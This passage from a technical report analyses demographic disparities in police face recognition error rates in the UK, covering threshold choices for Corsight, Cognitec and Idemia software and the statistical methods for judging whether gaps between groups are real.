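| 55 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 | 89.3% |
| 60 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 | 86.7% |
| 63 | None | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 | 83.1% |

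The false alerts fell very unevenly. These are the rates by group on the full list:

| Group | Threshold 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10.24% | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0.33% |
| Black men | 3.14% | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0% |
| Asian women | 4.34% | 0.75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 2.00% | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.22% | 0% |
| White women | 0.24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
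| White men | 0.35% | 0.23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 40, Black women set off false alerts about 43 times as often as white women. The custody photos were balanced by sex and ethnicity, so the number of photos of each group on the list cannot explain this gap. The differences between groups were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. At 55, there were too few false alerts to compare groups.

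Recognition of people who were on the list varied much less:

| Group | Threshold 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 96% | 94% | 91% | 88% | 85% | 81% |
| Black men | 99% | 97% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Asian women | 95% | 94% | 92% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Asian men | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 87% |
| White women | 94% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 83% |
| White men | 94% | 92% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 80% |

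Black women had by far the most false alerts, but the software recognised them no better than white women at most settings. A report of only recognition rates would have ranked Black women near the middle.

False alert rates also varied by age. At a threshold of 40, the rate was 5.5% for people aged 21 to 29, 1.2% for those aged 12 to 20 and 0.9% for those over 41. NIST, by contrast, found the most false matches among the youngest and oldest people. Half of the custody photos on the list showed people between 22 and 40, which may explain the difference, because young adults had more people their own age to be mistaken for.

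The College of Policing, which sets professional guidance for police in England and Wales, suggests that false alerts should be rarer than 1 in 1,000 in most deployments. The laboratory uses this figure to decide whether a gap matters. It calls the software equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, or if even the worst-affected group stays within the guideline. For Black women, the result depends on the length of the list:

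| Photos on the list | Threshold 50 | Threshold 45 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 1 in 375: breach | 1 in 199: breach | 1 in 98: breach |
| 1,800 | 1 in 3,700: within | 1 in 2,000: within | 1 in 980: breach |

By the same scaling, the rate for Black women reaches 1 in 1,000 with a list of about 6,700 photos at a threshold of 50, 3,600 at 45 and 1,800 at 40. Essex's lists, which average about 2,000 photos, would be within the guideline at 45 but not at 40. A list of 15,537 photos, the London average, would exceed it at all three thresholds with this software.

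Shortening the list does not narrow the relative gap. At a threshold of 50, Black women's false alert rate is about five times the overall rate on both lists. They made up 15% of the recruits, but their rate implies that they received about 16 of the 21 false alerts. The laboratory's criterion makes sense as a measure of how much harm people will suffer, because very few will be stopped when the list is short. But since one group receives three-quarters of the errors, "within the guideline" would describe the system more accurately than "equitable".

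The verdict also depends on who is on the list. In the laboratory's set, one photo in six shows a Black woman, which makes 3,000 on a list of 18,000. Suppose a real list of that length had 900. If false matches occur only within a group, Black women's rate at a threshold of 50 would fall from 1 in 375 to about 1 in 1,250, and a breach would become a pass with no change to the software, threshold or list length. If the list had 9,000 Black women, the rate would rise to about 1 in 125. A force should therefore count the people on its own list by group before relying on either verdict.

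All the figures for shorter lists assume that Corsight's software follows the formula, and NIST's warning gives some reason to check. If the false alert rate stayed constant as the list shrank, Black women's rate at a threshold of 50 would still be 2.67% on a list of 1,800, far outside the guideline. The laboratory could settle this by running its existing recordings against a random tenth of the photos. At a threshold of 40, the 3,988 passes produced roughly 117 false alerts on the full list, so the second run should produce about 12 if the formula holds and about 117 if the rate stays constant.

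## Choosing the threshold

A test of face recognition software produces error rates at several thresholds, and someone must choose one. After a warning in September 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold of a national search system, then lowered it again the next month. The system compares faces from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

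### The Cognitec results at five thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec with a list of about 180,000 photos and broke down the results by group. The table's false positive columns show the false positive identification rate (FPIR), and its correct match columns show the true positive identification rate (TPIR).

| Threshold | False positives, Black women | False positives, white men | Correct matches, Asian people | Correct matches, white people | Correct matches, Black people |
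|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 8.4% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0% | 99.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 97.9% | 91.3% | 86.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 makes the software look fairer when false positive rates are compared by ratio, but less fair when they are compared by difference. The ratio of the rate for Black women to the rate for white men falls from 24 to 8.5, while the difference grows from 37 percentage points to 63. As with long watchlists, the ratio falls because no rate can exceed 100%.

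The gap between two groups' error rates is a better guide for choosing a threshold than the ratio because it shows how many more errors one group gets. For every 100 searches in each group, Black women get 37 more false results than white men at 0.75 and 63 more at 0.70. Ratios are also unstable when one of the rates is close to zero. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that Black women had false positives almost 100 times as often as white women at certain settings. That comparison fits the results at 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. The laboratory ran roughly 800 such searches for white women, so 0.1% is about one search. At 0.70, where both groups had far more false positives, the ratio was less than five.

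Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes every false positive in the test, but it creates an 11-point gap in correct match rates between Asian and Black people. It also changes which group does worst. Black men had a false positive rate of only 0.4% at 0.80, but at 0.90 the software correctly matched only 83.0% of them, the lowest rate of any group. These misses mostly harm victims of crime, although police also use the system to identify missing and dead people.

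On these photos, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise, because no group had a false positive rate above 1.2% or a correct match rate below 95%. But the test photos were sharp and mostly taken from the front, and the real database is over 100 times as large as the laboratory's list, so a threshold that produced no false positives in the test may still produce some in real use.

### The increase and its reversal

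Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK. Police chiefs had received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the council then ordered forces to raise the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed the order the following month.

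The best argument for the reversal is that a match only starts an inquiry. A trained operator looks at the returned faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms and looks for other evidence. If they reliably reject false matches, each one takes a few minutes of their time, while a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. The Home Office also relies on this review, and told Wilding and Boffey that officers take no further action without carefully reviewing the results. It also said it had bought a replacement algorithm without significant bias.

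Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that wrong matches also waste police time. Others objected to the secrecy. The public learned of the bias in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had heard only the week before and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Preston, Lowe and colleagues, speaking for the elected officials who oversee police forces, said in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (2025) that the absence of known harm in individual cases was "more by luck than design".

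Later evidence has weakened the police case. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some made too few further inquiries before acting on one. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury after a face search. Thames Valley Police told him the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology, but denied racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves. If so, human review failed to catch the mistake. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but they could report only the mistakes they recognised.

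A "possible match" may be the right person or a stranger, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not necessarily mean a heavy loss of useful leads. The table gives two hypothetical sets of 100 searches that both fit the police figures.

| Per 100 searches | Sharp pictures | Poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People who are in the database | 15 | 50 |
| Right person returned, lower threshold | 15 | 45 |
| Only strangers returned, lower threshold | 41 | 11 |
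| Right person returned, higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Only strangers returned, higher threshold | 0 | 0 |

With sharp pictures, the higher threshold loses one correct lead and removes 41 false ones. With poor pictures, it loses 31 correct leads and removes 11 false ones. The laboratory's results are closer to those for sharp pictures, but many CCTV stills are poor, so the forces may have been right that they were losing useful leads. The police could check this by rerunning old searches at both thresholds, using cases where investigators later established the person's identity. Until they publish those counts, the 14% figure is weak evidence for either side.

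The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office's summary puts correct matches at "over 99%" at the police setting. In the laboratory's test, the rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below. If the police setting is in that range, Black women's false positive rate on the test list was at least 9.9%. According to the summary, the algorithm is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". That wording understates the problem if those circumstances include the everyday setting.

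### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office bought the new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photos as the Cognitec test. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no stranger scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

Outside that range, differences between groups returned. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the laboratory did not find the differences by sex and ethnicity statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a significant difference. The new algorithm therefore makes it easier to choose a good threshold, but a bad choice could still harm some groups more than others.

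The error-free range may also be narrower in real use. Blurred pictures lower the scores of correct matches, and a list of 19 million photos will probably contain strangers who score above 3,051. The laboratory found the range and measured the errors on the same photos, which tends to understate the errors. The police should confirm any threshold on new pictures from real cases, searched against a list of realistic size.

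The switch to the Idemia algorithm has been slow. In March 2026, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones was asked when forces would get it. Her written answer to Parliament, *Police* (2026), gave no date. She said police would test the new service "in the coming months" and that the results would inform decisions about a wider rollout. The government has committed £26 million to the service. Bot Mutiny reports that in November 2026 the inspectorate still found the police algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the old software was probably still in use when the inspectors visited. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If the police count possible matches as they did in 2024, the higher threshold is not back in use.

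Cognitec points out that the Home Office was running an old version of its product. A company manager told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The current version at the time was 5.9. Upgrading might therefore have narrowed the gap sooner than replacing the system, though the laboratory did not test the newer version.

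Jones also said that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. One chief constable sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the police chiefs' council, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to enforce standards. If Parliament agrees, this body outside the police could ask how the chief constable struck that balance.

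### Putting a cost on each error

To explain a choice of threshold, an operator has to say how bad each error is compared with the other. It should do this before seeing the error rates, or it may pick the costs that justify the setting it already prefers. For a threshold t, the expected cost per person is

Cost(t) = b × P(t) × cₚ + (1 − b) × B(t) × c_b.

Here b is the base rate, P(t) and B(t) are the rates of wrongful passes and wrongful blocks, and cₚ and c_b measure how bad one wrongful pass and one wrongful block are. The operator calculates the total at each available threshold and chooses the one with the lowest total. Only the ratio of cₚ to c_b affects the choice, so the operator just has to decide, for example, that one wrongful pass is as bad as four wrongful blocks.

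Where staff review each match, the expected loss from a false match is the time they take to review it, plus the harm of acting on it multiplied by the chance that they accept it. The inspectorate's findings suggest that staff accept false matches more often than the police assumed, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

The table uses the laboratory's test of Corsight's crowd-scanning software to estimate the effect of lowering the threshold from 55 to 50. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 100 of them are on the watchlist, and the list holds 2,000 photos, about the Essex average. The estimate assumes that the list has the laboratory's balanced mix of people and that the number of false alerts is proportional to the list's length.

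| | Average for everyone tested | If all the passers-by were Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Extra listed people recognised | 2.4 | 3 |
| Extra false alerts | 3.9 | 20 |
| False alerts per extra person recognised | 1.6 | about 7 |

If missing a listed person is as bad as four false alerts, the average result favours the lower threshold. The 2.4 extra people recognised are worth 9.6 false alerts, and the change causes only 3.9. For Black women, the gain is worth 12 false alerts but the change causes 20, so they are worse off. These figures are rough because they come from only about 16 false alerts at a threshold of 50 and five at 55. Still, an operator that looked only at the average would not notice the problem. It should recalculate the weighted total of errors for each group at the chosen threshold, and reconsider the threshold if any group does badly.

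In advice to Essex Police, Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, considered lowering their threshold from 55 to 51. He concluded that 1.7% more identifications were not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms. Comparing these percentages directly can easily mislead, because the first is a share of listed people and the second is a share of everyone else. In a crowd of 100,000 that includes 100 listed people, the lower threshold would produce about two more correct identifications and 230 more false alarms.

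But the figure of 0.23% seems to belong to the laboratory's full list of 180,000 photos. On a list of 2,000, lowering the threshold to 51 would cause only about three more false alerts in the same crowd. The case against 51 is therefore much weaker for Essex than it first appears from either set of numbers, and it depends mainly on who receives the extra alerts. When the threshold was lowered from 55 to 50 in the laboratory's test, about 11 of the 14 extra false alerts were for Black women.

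Some operators avoid stating how harmful each type of error is by setting a maximum rate for one type, such as the College of Policing's guideline of one false alert per 1,000 people. A limit is easier to check and explain. But it implies that false alerts below the limit do no harm and that no number of extra identifications could justify exceeding it, and few people would accept either claim if asked directly.

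### One threshold or several

Most operators use a single threshold for everyone. It is simple, and two people with the same score get the same treatment. But the largest group has the most influence on which threshold is best on average, so a small group can end up with most of the errors. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even a rule that applies to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the operator can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Public bodies such as the police must also consider how their decisions affect different groups.

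An operator can instead set a single threshold to suit the worst-off group, raising it for everyone until that group's error rate is acceptable. With the Cognitec software, keeping false positives at or below 2% for Black women would require a threshold of 0.85. This protects the group most at risk without recording anyone's race at the gate. It also means fewer correct matches for everyone else, including groups that had hardly any false positives at 0.80. Which group is worst off may also depend on the type of error. At 0.90, Black women had no false positives, but Black men had the most missed matches.

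Separate thresholds would avoid much of this loss. For each group, the next table uses the lowest of the laboratory's five thresholds that keeps false positives at or below 2%.

| Group | Own threshold | False positives | Correct matches | Correct matches if everyone is at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.85 | 1.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Black men | 0.80 | 0.4% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| Asian women | 0.85 | 0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
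| Asian men | 0.85 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| White women | 0.80 | 0.1% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| White men | 0.75 | 1.6% | 99.3% | 97.0% |

With separate thresholds, every group has at least 98% correct matches and at most 2% false positives. No single threshold in the test achieves this, so separate thresholds are the better choice if only error rates matter.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is difficult because the operator has to know which group each person belongs to. In a police search, the person in the picture is unknown, and guessing their ethnicity from a blurred still would add a new source of error. People of mixed ethnicity would have no obvious threshold. If users declared their own group, some would choose the one with the easiest threshold.

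A police force could avoid guessing people's ethnicity by attaching the threshold to each custody photo, since police often record the ethnicity of people they arrest. This would also protect the person in the database, who is the one a false match harms. But the force would still be treating people differently by race. For example, it would treat a white man with a score of 0.78 as a possible suspect, but not a Black woman with the same score.

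A score of 0.78 is statistically weaker evidence against the Black woman, because strangers in her group reach that score far more often, but this may not be a defence in law. The Equality Act also bans direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race, and it allows almost no justification when that characteristic is race. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. An age gate with a higher challenge age for girls would raise similar questions about sex discrimination.

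A single threshold, set after checking the worst-off group, therefore seems the best choice for most operators. If it rejects too many correct matches, the operator should look for a better algorithm before considering separate thresholds. On the laboratory's photos, Idemia's software at a threshold of 3,500 did better for every group than Cognitec's did with six separate thresholds.

### Thresholds borrowed from another product

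Biometric Update reports that Essex Police's impact assessment took a threshold of "0.6 or above" from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. The force was using Corsight's software, so the assessment gave no evidence that false positive rates would be fair across groups on the force's cameras.

Developers scale their scores differently, so the National Physical Laboratory warns against comparing thresholds across algorithms. Every search in the Idemia test returned someone with a score above 1,000, so a threshold of 0.9 copied from Cognitec would let through a stranger every time, and the mistake would be obvious. Copying is more dangerous when the scales look alike, because a threshold of 0.6 is plausible for many products. On Cognitec's software, nearly a third of searches for unlisted people returned a stranger at a threshold of 0.70, and 0.6 would let through at least as many.

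If 0.6 corresponds to 60 on Corsight's scale, the laboratory's later results show that the minimum threshold Essex Police borrowed was fairly cautious. The force could not have known this when it wrote the assessment. On the same assumption, the threshold it actually used, 55, was below that minimum.

An operator changing software should keep its target error rate and find the threshold that produces that rate on the new product. It needs to do the same after a major update. Even then, two products with similar overall error rates may have very different rates for particular groups. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software had an overall false positive rate of 2.7%, with 9.9% for Black women and 0% for white men. At a threshold of 2,212, Idemia's had an overall rate of 2.0%, with 3.8% for Black women and 1.9% for white men.

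## Judging whether a measured gap is real and how large it is

At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software produced seven false alerts on its full list of 180,000 photos, all from three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five alerts in about ten walks past the cameras, while one Black man and one Asian man set off one each. The false alert rate was 0.83% for Black women and zero for white people. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference and called the software equitable at this threshold. At a threshold of 40, the same recordings gave false alert rates of 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women, and the differences between groups were highly significant.

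### What "not significant" means

To test for significance, a statistician assumes that the groups have the same true error rate, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those measured. By convention, a difference is significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The laboratory's p-value for false alerts by ethnicity was 0.24 at a threshold of 55 and below 0.001 at 40.

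A simpler calculation gives much the same answer at 55. The laboratory's three ethnic groups contained 377 people, 111 of them Black. A random draw of three people from the 377 would include two or more Black people about 21% of the time, so two out of three is weak evidence of a gap.

The result is also weak evidence that the error rates are equal. Only three people set off alerts, so this simple test would have been significant only if all three had been Black, which would happen by chance 2.5% of the time. If Black people were really five times as likely as others to set off a false alert, all three would be Black only about 31% of the time, so the test would miss the gap about two times out of three.

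Essex Police cite the laboratory's result as one reason for believing that a threshold of 55 delivers "an equitable policing response". The result can't support that much confidence about false alerts, and the Cambridge test of the force's own cameras suggests that Black people are more likely to be misidentified. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was one-quarter Black. Chance alone would produce four or more only about 4% of the time.

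### Why the laboratory judges at operating settings

The National Physical Laboratory used a long list to make differences easier to see, but it defines equitability by what happens to people in real use. If a police force's system ignores every score below 55, a gap among scores of 40 to 54 does not lead officers to stop anyone. This is a good reason to judge harm at the threshold the force uses.

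The results at 40 are better evidence on the separate question of whether the software scores some groups differently, because they include more than a hundred false alerts. Black women had the highest false alert rate at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The underlying difference is unlikely to disappear at just the point where alerts become too rare to measure it. A gap most likely still exists at 55, though its size is unknown, and it probably affects few people when the list is short.

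The laboratory's rule also makes a smaller test easier to pass, because software counts as equitable if the differences are not significant. With 40 recruits instead of 401, there would probably have been no false alerts at 55. The laboratory did choose its sample size with this in mind, noting that fewer people would have made real differences harder to detect.

### Confidence intervals for rare errors

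A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is how much the rate would typically vary if the tester repeated the test with new people. For Black women at 55, the rate and the standard error are both 0.83%, so the interval runs from −0.8% to 2.5%, even though an error rate can't be negative. The formula fails here because it assumes that repeated results would follow a bell curve, and they would not when the measured rate depends on one woman's result.

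A reader can spot this problem in a published table by checking whether the standard error equals the error rate. The two are always equal when one person accounts for all of a group's errors and the tester averages over people. The laboratory's figures match this pattern for Black men (both 0.20%) and Asian men (both 0.22%).

Counting people is safer than counting walks. Of the 60 Black women tested, one set off at least one false alert. An exact calculation, which doesn't rely on a bell curve, gives a range of 0.04% to 8.9% for the true share. The rate per walk cannot be higher than this share, so 8.9% is a cautious upper limit for both.

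If nobody in a group of n people had an error, the upper limit on the true share of people who have one is about 3/n. At that share, p, the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − p)^n, is about 5%. None of the 82 white women had a false alert, so their true share could be as high as 3/82, or about 3.7%.

| Group, threshold 55 | People | People with a false alert | False alerts per walk | Plausible share of people affected |
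|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 1 | 0.83% | 0.04% to 8.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 1 | 0.20% | 0.05% to 10.4% |
| Asian women | 53 | 0 | 0% | up to 5.7% |
| Asian men | 45 | 1 | 0.22% | 0.06% to 11.8% |
| White women | 82 | 0 | 0% | up to 3.7% |
| White men | 86 | 0 | 0% | up to 3.5% |

All six ranges overlap almost completely. The data fit a large gap in either direction, or none.

### Ten walks by one person

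The 60 Black women made about 600 walks. If the walks were independent, the standard error of a 0.83% rate would be √(0.0083 × 0.9917 / 600), or 0.37%. The actual standard error is more than twice that, because a woman who resembles someone on the list will resemble them on every walk. The 600 walks therefore estimate this rate only about as precisely as 120 independent walks would.

The laboratory allowed for this by calculating an error rate for each recruit and then comparing the groups' averages. *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) uses the bootstrap instead. A computer draws people at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has a new sample of the same size, and it includes all of a person's attempts each time that person is drawn. After thousands of repeats, the spread of the results shows how much each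 rate could vary by chance. Drawing single attempts instead of people would make the results look more certain than they are.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose one group's error rate is 1% and another's is 2%. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, a tester who records one attempt per person needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 2,300. The number rises steeply as errors become rarer:

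| Error rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Testing each person several times reduces the number of people needed, but correlation between a person's attempts limits the reduction. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between them is ρ, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many total attempts as if all attempts were independent. With ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the tester needs about 650 people per group, compared with 2,300 making one attempt each. If the ten attempts were independent, about 230 people would be enough.

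Few street trials can recruit 650 people from every group, let alone 23,500. Lowering the threshold or lengthening the list is an easy way to produce enough errors to compare, and this is the best argument for publishing results at settings that no operator would use.

### Testing many groups at once

A tester who compares enough groups will eventually find a statistically significant gap by chance. The National Physical Laboratory published 16 significance tests, covering differences by sex, ethnicity, the two combined, and age, for both kinds of error at thresholds 55 and 40. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

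The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives a significance cutoff of 0.0031. With that cutoff, the variation in false alerts by ethnicity (p < 0.001) would still be statistically significant, but the variation in recognition of listed people by ethnicity at threshold 40 (p = 0.043) would not. The laboratory made no correction, and pointed out that corrections make it easier to miss real differences.

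An overall test of several groups can also miss a gap between two of them. At 55, the software recognised 94.3% of Black men's passes and 86.5% of white men's, with standard errors of 1.4 and 2.1 points. The gap of 7.8 points has a standard error of √(1.4² + 2.1²), or 2.5 points, so the p-value is about 0.002. Six groups form 15 pairs, so someone who picks the most extreme pair after seeing the results should require a p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The gap narrowly meets that requirement, although the laboratory's test of all six groups together gave p = 0.15.

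Some of this gap may have arisen because recruits were spread unevenly over the filming days. Even so, the laboratory's data are closer to the Cambridge finding than the laboratory's own conclusion suggests. The Cambridge finding was that the software recognised Black participants significantly more often.

Schuckers and colleagues calculate one margin of error for all groups. They record the largest deviation in any group in each bootstrap sample, then set the margin wide enough to cover nearly all of these deviations. In simulations with 800 people, ten attempts each and an error rate of 2.5%, the 95% margin averaged 1.4 points for three groups and 2.3 points for 13 overlapping ones. An auditor who wants to check more groups therefore has to recruit more people or accept a less sensitive test.

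### Reversing the burden of proof

Unlike an ordinary significance test, which assumes equal error rates until the data show otherwise, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a gap. Before anyone sees the results, the buyer or regulator sets a margin, the largest gap they would accept. The supplier then has to show that the true gap is smaller. In the usual version, the supplier passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin.

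At threshold 55, the Corsight software recognised 90.8% of Black people's passes and 87.6% of white people's, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The gap is 3.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.3 to 6.7. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero. The software also fails an equivalence test with a five-point margin, because the gap could be as large as 6.7 points. It would pass with a ten-point margin, so the test is worthless if the margin is chosen after seeing the results.

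A small test no longer helps the supplier, because testing fewer people widens the interval. The drawback is that the test needs many people. If two groups both have a true error rate of 1%, it takes about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than one percentage point.

Testing each group against a fixed limit, such as the College of Policing's guideline of one false alert per 1,000 people, may be more useful for false alerts. On the full list, the cautious upper limit on the false alert rate for Black women was 8.9%. If false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list, as the laboratory assumes, that upper limit becomes about 1 in 110 with 18,000 photos and 1 in 1,100 with 1,800. The test supports the claim that the software stays within the guideline for Black women on the shorter list, but not on the longer one. The laboratory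 called the software equitable at 55 for both list sizes.

### Difference, ratio, geometric mean and Gini coefficient

Once a gap looks real, someone usually wants to express it as a single number. There are four common ways to do this for a set of groups with error rates x₁ to x_M:

- The difference is the highest rate minus the lowest.
- The ratio is the highest rate divided by the lowest.
- The worst rate can also be divided by the geometric mean, (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_M)^(1/M). This depends less on the single lowest rate, which may be low by luck.
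- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, averages the gaps between all pairs of groups and divides by twice the mean rate μ:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2M(M − 1)μ).

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. The formula includes a correction for small numbers of groups. Without it, the coefficient for two groups could never exceed 0.5. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) also uses this correction for software that verifies people by their voices.

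Hanaoka and colleagues publish the Gini coefficient of the rates at which age-estimation software judged 17-year-old boys from six regions to be 25 or older. The table compares three of the 33 algorithms. The other measures are calculated from the published rates.

| | Hangzhuo AIlu | CyberLink (July 2025) | Idemia (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest regional rate | 34% | 2% | 0% |
| Highest regional rate | 68% | 5% | 3% |
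| Difference | 34 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 2.5 | undefined |
| Worst over geometric mean | 1.3 | 1.7 | undefined |
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The Hangzhuo AIlu algorithm is the second most equal of the 33 by Gini coefficient, and Idemia's is the least equal. But the AIlu algorithm passes at least a third of the boys from every region, while Idemia's passes at most 3% of the boys from any region. A shop that chose the AIlu algorithm over Idemia's because of its Gini coefficient would sell alcohol to far more children in every group.

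The Gini coefficient also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If the tester counts the boys whom the software correctly stops, Idemia's rates run from 97% to 100% and its coefficient falls from about 0.75 to 0.006. AIlu's coefficient rises slightly, to 0.17, and the ranking reverses. The difference between the highest and lowest rates stays at 3 percentage points for Idemia and 34 for AIlu.

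Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, give the extreme case of face recognition software that declares every pair of faces a match. Its false match rate is 100% for everyone, so it is perfectly fair if fairness means only equal error rates. They suggest keeping only the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both accuracy and equality. In NIST's 2019 data, this left nine of 127 algorithms. Buyers still have to choose among the nine, but they can see how much accuracy they would lose for each gain in equality.

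Ratios between error rates are unreliable when errors are rare. Schuckers and colleagues replace a rate of zero with 1.5/n, where n is the number of people tested in the group, so that they can calculate a ratio. For the 82 white women in the Corsight test, this would give an assumed rate of 1.8%, twice the measured rate for Black women. In their simulations with 400 people and 13 groups, chance alone could make a group's rate differ from the average by a factor of more than 500, while the margin for the difference between the two was only 3.5 percentage points.

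The choice of groups also changes the Gini coefficient. For Corsight's false alerts at threshold 40, it is 0.48 when comparing women with men, but 0.62 across the six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. For this reason, *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022), which introduced a Gini-based score for biometrics, recommends stating the groups and their sizes. That score also combines false matches and false non-matches into one number, so a buyer can't tell which error rate differs between groups.

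### What the standard requires and what a report should show

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) is the international standard for these tests. It covers systems that recognise people and explicitly excludes age estimation, though most of its planning rules would work there too.

Before the test, testers must write a plan that states the groups, the error rates of interest and the size of gap that matters. The plan must also give a target sample size and the accepted risks of finding a gap that does not exist and of missing one that does. It should state the statistical tests and the expected uncertainty. Testers should not guess people's groups from the photos under test, and they must report any difference between the test conditions and real use.

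The standard includes all four summary measures. The difference and ratio are for comparing two groups, and the other two are for more than two. It leaves regulators and buyers to decide what gap is acceptable. A supplier's claim to follow the standard is therefore useful for showing that the test was orderly, but it does not show that the product treats groups alike. In its Corsight report, the National Physical Laboratory claims conformity only with two older parts of the same series, which cover biometric testing in general. ISO listed Part 10 for revision in January 2025, three months after publishing it.

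Summary measures cannot replace each group's error rates. WHO's *Interpreting summary measures of health inequality*, which deals with the same problem in public health, recommends looking at the figures for each group and calculating several measures, because absolute and relative measures can conflict. NIST's tables for one-to-one matching likewise show the best and worst rates beside the ratios and Gini coefficients.

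A report should show, for every group, the number of people tested, attempts, errors, and people who had errors. It should give both error rates at the threshold in use, each with a confidence interval, and an upper limit for any observed rate of zero. The difference between the worst and best groups is the best single summary. A ratio is also useful when even the best group has a fair number of errors. The report should also include results from a lower threshold or longer list, labeled as settings the operator doesn't use.

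## Turning error rates into numbers of people affected

To find out how many people a system harms, an auditor has to multiply each error rate by the number of people who could suffer that error. For example, a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alerts when 100,000 people walk past the camera. The number of people who could suffer each error depends on the base rate, which is the share of people reaching the gate whom the system should stop.
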